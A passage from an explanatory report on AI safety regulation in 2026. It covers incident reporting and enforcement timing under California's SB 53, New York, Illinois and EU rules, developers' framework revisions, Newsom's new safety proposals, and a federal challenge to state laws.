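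Outsiders can see little of what companies have reported, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, under Section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code. New York's first is due a year later and Illinois's in 2029, and both will combine the incidents and leave out companies' names. The EU's AI Office does not have to announce its requests to companies for information, so a request may stay private unless it leads to a formal case.

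It is also too early to judge enforcement by fines. Even with experienced supervisors already inside the banks, the European Central Bank took more than two and a half years after its first climate deadline to publish its first penalty. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the Commission had been able to fine AI developers for four months.

The laws only partly explain why the frameworks changed in 2026. The leading developers had published fuller texts by July, shortly before the EU's enforcement powers began, and the timing suggests that legal deadlines helped. Anthropic's February rewrite and OpenAI's decision in August to revise its framework seem to have had other causes. The state laws all allow a company to lower its standards if it publishes the change and a justification.

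California may soon go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also signed laws on independent verification organisations and on a state register of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published that November, sets out the resulting proposals. The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development and wider reporting of incidents. These recommendations are not yet law, but they would supply the minimum that SB 53 lacks.

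An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California's and New York's laws could be prime targets (DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Until the courts or Congress decide whether the state laws stand, developers have some reason to do the minimum and wait, much as banks put off building systems for Basel III rules that governments kept postponing.
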